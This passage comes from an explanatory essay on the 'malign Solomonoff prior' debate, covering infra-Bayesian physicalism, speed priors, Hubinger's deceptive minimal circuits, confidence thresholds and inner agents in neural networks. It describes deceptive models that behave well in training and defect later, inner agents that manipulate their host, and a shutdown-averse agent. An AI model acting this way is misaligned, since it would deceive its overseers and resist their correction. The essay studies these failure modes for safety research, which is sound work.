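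Extra copies with the same history don't help. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms might seem to be two copies of an AI, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is one copy or two. In her theory, the universe either runs the agent on a given history or does not, perhaps with some probability. Wei Dai's trillion simulations of a planet would therefore count no more than one, and the 40-bit lead in his example would disappear.

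A further rule increases the computation that simulations need. The agent takes responsibility for a decision only if the universe has also run the agent's code on every earlier part of the history that led to the decision. Kosoy and Appel adopted this rule because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Simulators therefore can't start a copy halfway through with invented memories and have its choices count. They would have to run the agent's history from the beginning.

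### What Christiano thinks remains

Kosoy told Christiano that malign hypotheses remain in her theory but lose their "astronomical advantage" in complexity. Christiano replied that, because of the anthropic update, removing bridge rules would not bring the intended hypothesis within the roughly 30 bits that a confidence threshold might allow.

Kosoy asked what could make up the difference, since without bridge rules, she said, only the laws of physics are left, and she saw nothing about those laws that a malign hypothesis would explain better. If she is right, the simulators lead by at most 50 bits in the invented comparison. That is far less than 90, but it still means odds of about 10^15 to 1, so it could overcome a threshold of 30 bits.

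The 50-bit limit also assumes that our world's laws and starting state guarantee that someone builds the agent. If they leave this to chance, the anthropic update could be worth more. According to Kosoy and Appel, a physicalist agent gives more influence to hypotheses that make its own existence likely. This lets it learn from the theory of evolution, whereas a Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted. But simulators who deliberately run the agent also make its existence likely. If our world had a 2^(−40) chance of producing this particular AI, and the simulators, who seek out AIs in powerful positions, had a 2^(−20) chance of running it, the simulators would gain 20 bits.

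Christiano's objection is therefore strongest if the agent's existence depends on a long series of accidents that simulators can predict better than the laws of our world do. If simulators have to try every possibility to reproduce those accidents, they gain much less. Neither Christiano nor Kosoy gave a calculation showing which case is more realistic.

### Reflection and embedded agents

Wentworth thought that simulators matter only where Solomonoff induction's guarantees fail, such as in worlds that respond to the predictor's output. He therefore expected the solution to come from a different kind of progress, a theory of reflection that would explain how an agent can reason about agents like itself. He thought this theory, combined with a good account of agents that are part of their world, would make malign hypotheses go away without any special effort. He suggested that infra-Bayesianism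 might be an example, but he hadn't studied it enough to be confident.

Christiano thought Kosoy and Wentworth were talking about different things. Removing bridge rules changes how an agent finds itself in the world but doesn't address the circularity that breaks Solomonoff's guarantees. He also doubted that it would help to fix the circularity, for example with reflective oracles, which let programs reason about programs like themselves.

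A predictor with access to such an oracle can include worlds that contain predictors like itself among its hypotheses, but Christiano thought it would have the same problem with simulators. The invented comparison supports him, because an oracle doesn't shorten the 300-bit bridge rule.

The same limitation applies to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which address assumptions that Wentworth had in mind. An agent that predicts its actions as well as its observations still predicts a first-person stream, and a program that does this by simulating the whole world still needs a bridge rule.

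### Would the AI and its user agree?

Kosoy hopes physicalism would prevent an AI from believing in simulators when its user has no reason to. Her conjecture that agents in the same universe would agree applies only if they all follow her theory. She told Christiano that she had neither proved it nor stated it exactly.

Different bridge rules would no longer make the AI and its user disagree, but differences in their evidence still could. The Oracle and the farmer in Matolcsi's story disagree for this reason, and he never mentions bridge rules in his argument. The theorem would need some condition about shared evidence to exclude such cases.

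If the simulators also ran the user's code, the AI and the user might both conclude that they were in a simulation. Kosoy would then have agreement between the two, but the simulators could still influence both. The conjecture also doesn't cover users who don't reason as physicalists, and Kosoy and Appel think humans probably aren't perfect physicalists.

It is also unclear whether two agents must agree about which programs the universe runs. The bridge transform counts any mathematical fact that a hypothesis assumes as physically present, so the result seems to depend on what the agent already knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that once an agent in the universe learns a fact, the fact is present in that agent's physical state, and that another agent who knows the first one is rational should accept this. They suggest building a formal theory around this idea.

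### What a physicalist agent can value

The agent's values could make a bridge rule necessary again. If an agent wanted paperclips, each hypothesis would need a rule for finding paperclips among whatever particles or fields it described. Simulators could make that rule simpler by writing a description of our world in terms of paperclips, and putting it in a part of their own universe that is easy to specify.

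Kosoy and Appel avoid this by defining values over the programs that the universe runs and what those programs output. An agent that wants paperclips starts with a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a clear meaning, and wants the universe to run the calculations that make up a world full of paperclips. Kosoy accepts that such an agent does not distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Simulators could therefore reward it by running the right programs in their own universe.

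There is also a restriction on these values, called the monotonicity principle. Running more programs can never make the outcome worse. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Writing L for the agent's loss, where less is better, the principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both), and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

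The agent may prefer red to green, but it can't prefer having neither experience to having one of them. This follows from the lower bound in the bridge transform. The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, because the program might be hidden in some finer detail of physics. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it always assumes that a program it dislikes is running, so trying to prevent it is pointless.

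The restriction conflicts with ordinary human values. Under it, the destruction of the universe has to be the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world full of suffering can never be bad overall. Simulators couldn't frighten an agent with such values by threatening to add suffering, but the agent would also have no reason to prevent that suffering. A selfish agent would count its own death as the worst outcome, which Kosoy and Appel recognise as a drawback for anyone who might need to shut it down.

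Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the theory. An agent might also prefer death to some experiences because it never fully believes that death is the end. Or people could accept the consequences. Kosoy and Appel add that an AI with this restriction might still act well in most realistic situations. It would go wrong when it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, but they think something else would probably have gone terribly wrong by then.

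A year after the original post, Kosoy still considered the restriction the strongest objection to her theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) also calls it the theory's biggest limitation and presents new definitions that remove it. One way is to let hypotheses specify directly which programs run, subject to weaker conditions. Roughly, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs must run together. A hypothesis can then specify that a program is not running, which makes it possible for an agent to want that.

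Even without the restriction, much of the theory remains unfinished. The original version covers only finite sets of states and programs, and Kosoy and Appel had not proved any bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns. They did prove that when a boundary between agent and environment really exists and nobody simulates the agent, a selfish physicalist evaluates each policy exactly as a Cartesian agent would. Physicalism can therefore reproduce the older theory under those conditions, but the proof doesn't show how a physicalist agent would learn to reject simulators.

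### Could a Cartesian agent become a physicalist?

Kosoy suspects that a Cartesian agent can learn physicalism, so designers might not have to build it in. The main obstacle is that a physicalist has to look for its own source code, which means a Cartesian hypothesis that reproduces physicalist reasoning must contain that code. AIXI isn't computable, so it has no finite code to include.

A computable agent could consider such a hypothesis but might give it very little weight. If the agent's code can't be compressed below a million bits, the hypothesis is at least a million bits long. Kosoy and Appel expect highly intelligent Cartesian agents to need a great deal of data to overcome this penalty. A physicalist agent would likewise be slow to believe in a real boundary between itself and the world.

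Kosoy later told Filan that an agent might get around the penalty by using an external computer, if that computer can run a short version of the agent's code. In her toy example, an AIXI agent has a computer with a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any program will ever stop. AIXI is a short program on that computer, so the agent can describe itself briefly and define a physicalist hypothesis.

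The learned hypothesis would still be the kind of inner agent that Kosoy worries about, with an incentive to increase its own weight. To take an invented example, if the inner agent could influence its host's actions, it might prefer that the host cover the camera with a towel, because black pixels are easy to predict.

For this reason, Kosoy sees advantages in making an AI physicalist from the start. She also thinks designers need the theory even if an AI can learn physicalism on its own, because it may end up with a very different hypothesis from the one they expect.

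## What the parties conclude about reasoners with limited computing power

Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, but people disagree about how much this protects real reasoners from simulators' influence. If simulators gain this influence because the prior ignores running time, a designer could penalise slow programs. If their influence depends on a calculation that no computer can finish, it may never affect real machines. But if the cause is first-person reasoning, as Kosoy thinks, limited computing power protects an AI only until it becomes more capable.

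### Charging for running time

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior that also takes speed into account. Roughly, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets the weight

2^(−ℓ) / t = 2^(−(ℓ + log₂ t)).

Each doubling of the running time therefore adds a penalty of one bit. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the two lengths from the earlier comparison.

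| Hypothesis | Program length (bits) | log₂ of running time | Total penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Malign | 610 | 850 | 1,460 |
| Rough model of the camera's surroundings | 1,300 | 40 | 1,340 |

The simulators' program takes 2^50 times as long as the intended one, because the simulators have to evolve and then simulate our universe. This cuts their advantage from 90 bits to 40. To remove it, their program would have to be 2^90 (about 10^27) times slower than the intended one. Xu told a commenter that limits on time and memory penalise every hypothesis, and doubted that they would penalise universes with simulators more than others.

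The rough model starts with more weight than either the malign or the intended hypothesis because it doesn't simulate a universe. But it will make mistakes that an exact simulation would not. Once these mistakes have lowered its weight by 120 bits, the malign hypothesis catches up, and the intended one catches up at 160 bits. A logarithmic penalty on running time therefore delays hypotheses that simulate slow universes but doesn't exclude them. A strict time limit could exclude them, but it would also exclude the intended hypothesis.

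A computer can calculate a speed prior, but not quickly. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proposes a variant that learns to predict data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Calculating the variant takes longer than polynomial time, and the paper shows only that doubly exponential time is enough. A procedure that took 2^(2^n) steps for n bits of data would need more than 10^308 steps for ten bits, so real machines could only approximate this prior as well.

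### Fast programs that search for slower ones

AI safety researchers have a further reason to be interested in speed. A deceptive model behaves well during training so that training will select it, then behaves differently later. Unlike an honest model, it has to use extra computation to check whether training is over, so a strong enough penalty on computation might eliminate it. Christiano asked in *Open question* whether this works for minimal circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates with no loops, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one that solves it with the fewest gates.

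Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that even a minimal circuit could behave deceptively. Suppose a circuit has to solve many image-classification problems, each with its own training examples. Storing the answers takes more gates for each added problem, while a single learning procedure can handle them all. With enough problems, the smallest circuit will contain a learning procedure, which searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs it.

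The fastest search may not find the fastest model. For illustration, suppose one search takes a million steps to find a model that runs in 50,000, and another takes a billion steps to find a model that runs in 10,000. A penalty on total time favours the first search, although its model is five times slower, which leaves more time for deception. If the quickest searches look for simple models, and the simplest models that do well are deceptive, then penalising total time favours deceptive models, just as favouring simplicity does.

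Hubinger's proof combines many tasks into one by choosing at random which of them the circuit must perform. The smallest circuit that does well enough on average across the original tasks is also the smallest for the combined task. If that circuit finds and runs a deceptive model on any of the original tasks, the combined task has a deceptive minimal circuit. As one commenter noticed, the proof does not depend on what "deceptive" means or on whether the circuit searches. It also does not show that there is any set of tasks for which the smallest circuit runs a deceptive model on one of them.

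Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would not have the finished policy built in, since a penalty on computation should remove unnecessary searching along with unnecessary plotting. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. No table could hold every answer, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter agreed that a table would fail but still expected good shortcuts tailored to the problem to beat a general search. Hubinger concluded that a speed penalty can't be the whole solution, though it might be part of one.

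Later work tries to repair the idea by making the inner search prefer fast models too. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a toy version that starts one program after another and advances all of them a step at a time. Changing how quickly new programs started produced abrupt jumps in behaviour, and the exercise gave little insight into how to pass the preference for speed on to the inner search. The same review discusses a proposal to penalise average running time instead of the maximum. If only the maximum counts, a program that needs a million steps for its hardest input could use its spare time on easier inputs to plan.

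The danger Hubinger describes comes from an ordinary learned program with aims of its own. It does not come from the simulators in Christiano's original story, because simulating their universe would take too long for a fast circuit.

### Why several participants expect little practical effect

One commenter on Xu's post estimated that a direct search for short programs would reach only those of about 800 bits before the universe ran out of usable energy, even if every atom in the universe could check one program per Planck time, the tiny natural unit of time in physics. Both hypotheses in the invented comparison are shorter than 800 bits, but running either would take vastly longer than one Planck time.

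Xu agrees that the prior's malignity probably doesn't matter in practice because the prior is so hard to approximate, but thinks similar arguments apply to cases that do matter. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, notes that any robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply, and is unsure whether the question is purely academic. Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, expects the prior's malignity not to matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term. He thinks there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful Oracle would be hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

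In a 2022 LessWrong post, Charlie Steiner accepted that the prior is malign but argued that this is not a big deal. He had expected it not to be malign, because there seemed to be too few simple universes to manipulate all the complicated ones. But when he compared rough program lengths, the laws of physics and the rules for reading out data seemed to take about the same number of bits on both sides, so the result depended on how many bits each side needed to pick out one particular reasoner.

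A program that only describes our universe must also specify which of all similar reasoners is the one making the prediction, while simulators need only specify which of those who consult the prior it is. This saves the simulators about 30 bits if one reasoner in a billion consults the prior, and nothing if everyone does. Steiner concluded that the first person to use an exact Solomonoff predictor for a crucial decision should not trust it, but that nobody has such a device.

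Steiner also doubted that the problem would carry over to approximations. A version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time gives no weight to universes it cannot run, and he thought the same was true of a neural network of fixed size. Such a network might still develop an inner agent with its own aims, but he considered this a different problem. The agent would emerge because pursuing goals is a useful way to solve problems, whereas simulators matter in the Solomonoff prior mainly because they have enough computing power to simulate other universes.

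Kosoy replies that an AI can infer simulators' probable behavior without running their universe, which might also let it avoid most of a speed penalty.

Steiner thought this inference would be very hard. When a reader suggested that an AI could guess what the most likely simulators want, he answered that simple laws do not produce creatures with simple desires, and cited our own universe as an example. He added that even if the AI knew the simulators' desires, it would usually be unclear which answer would serve them. He allowed for exceptions, such as a universe-destroying bomb connected to the predictor and set to explode if the next bit is 1. In that case, one could reasonably guess that most simulators would want a 0.

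Important decisions may resemble the bomb example more often than ordinary ones do, because their consequences are larger and easier to foresee. Steiner's objection is still strong for present systems, and nobody has shown how a limited reasoner could estimate simulators' wishes well enough to act on them. But the difficulty of this inference is a weak basis for safety because it is "not robust to scale", as Kosoy warned about metacosmology.

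### Confidence thresholds

If malign hypotheses can influence a real AI, its designers could try to limit the harm without finding and removing them. With a confidence threshold, for example, the AI acts only when all hypotheses above some minimum probability agree. Otherwise, it stops and asks a human.

Suppose the minimum is one in a billion, or about 2^(−30), and the malign hypothesis is 20 bits ahead of the intended one. The intended hypothesis has a probability of about one in a million, so the AI still considers it. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the simulators lie. Their predictions then differ, so the AI asks for help, and the answer refutes the malign hypothesis before any harm is done.

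If the malign hypotheses lead by 90 bits, the AI ignores the intended hypothesis, finds no disagreement among the hypotheses it considers, and acts on the lie. Christiano told Kosoy that thresholds stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 percent of the probability. For a threshold to work, the intended hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of them. Kosoy hoped that infra-Bayesian physicalism would bring it close enough, but in the invented comparison the simulators could still lead by 50 bits.

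Designers can't simply lower the minimum probability until it includes the intended hypothesis, because the AI would then have to take many absurd hypotheses seriously. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most about a billion hypotheses can be above a minimum of 2^(−30) at any one time. If each question to the human eliminated only one of them, the AI might have to ask a billion questions. With a minimum of 2^(−90), it might have to ask about 10^27. A human who had answered one question every second since the Big Bang would have answered fewer than 10^18. These are worst cases, because a typical question would eliminate many hypotheses at once.

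A threshold also works only if the human knows the right answer and the AI can wait for it. Neither is certain when the question is whether an unfamiliar plan would end in disaster.

### An inductor weaker than its own hypotheses

Christiano came to think that the malign prior was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He thought the problem arose when a reasoner was much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, a situation that designers should avoid anyway.

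An AI's developers presumably want it to be as intelligent as its computing power allows. If its learning procedure finds and runs a hypothesis much more intelligent than the AI as a whole, the AI is using its resources poorly. Deleting that hypothesis would make the AI safer but even less capable, putting it at a greater disadvantage against competitors that kept theirs. Christiano thinks it is better to aim for an AI that already reasons as well as any hypothesis it could find.

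Kosoy objected that an AI reasoning only about the simulators could reach the malign conclusion without wasting computation on a superior intelligence. Christiano agreed that this was better and "not completely pathological", but it still seemed bad to him.

Christiano and Kosoy describe different ways for a limited reasoner to fail. Christiano's remedy works against an agent that wins by predicting better than its host. It works less well against Kosoy's Holy One, who is already far more capable than the people around her and believes in the simulators because of her own careful reasoning.

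### The implicit prior of neural networks

In 2020 Christiano applied his concern about better reasoners to neural networks. A network's design and training make some patterns easier for it to learn than others, which acts as an implicit prior. He thought this prior was "wrong" in that it failed to capture what people really believe about the world. An agent with time to think could reason its way to a better prior, for example by considering only worlds that explain why it exists. A network might therefore learn to predict well by first learning such an agent.

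The indirect route is shorter if the agent's better prior saves more bits than it takes to specify the agent, as with Xu's programs wrapped in "exec". Christiano's realistic example was a network trained to answer informal questions in ordinary language. It might do this through an inner agent that reasons about how people use words so that it can produce answers they will accept.

Christiano worried that such an agent might answer well only on the kinds of question that people can check, which would put AIs that need to answer other questions at a disadvantage. He also worried that it might have some unrelated goal and give good answers only while it had a reason to. He said it was unclear how serious either problem would be in practice, but he considered both major obstacles in theory.

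He preferred to give the system a better prior from the start, so that no inner agent could outperform it. In one version of the idea, the system uses its data to learn a text Z of background knowledge, which might include rules of logic, general facts and estimates of important quantities. For data consisting of questions x and answers y, the system looks for the Z with the highest value of

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z), summed over all the examples.

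People judge how plausible Z is and how likely each answer would be if Z were true, and networks learn to imitate both judgements, so nobody has to read the whole data set. One reviewer pointed out that the proposal rewards a system for generalising as people do but cannot guarantee that the system will. An inner agent could still imitate human judgements for reasons of its own.

Christiano conjectured that the argument extends to neural networks, and later theoretical work comparing them with Solomonoff induction bears on that conjecture only indirectly. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) supports treating language models as limited versions of the ideal predictor. But a model could approximate the ideal predictor's output on ordinary text without containing an agent that makes those predictions for its own purposes.

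Work on what training selects for is more relevant. A critic of Hubinger's premise argued that explicit search is not the most efficient way to solve the tasks current networks face, so we should not expect gradient descent to favour it. Another observation in the same discussion was that gradient descent doesn't reward speed. A standard network does a fixed amount of calculation each time it runs, and training favours small weights within that limit. The network can't simulate a universe full of simulators within that limit, but an inner agent of the kind Christiano described in 2020 would only have to fit inside the network.
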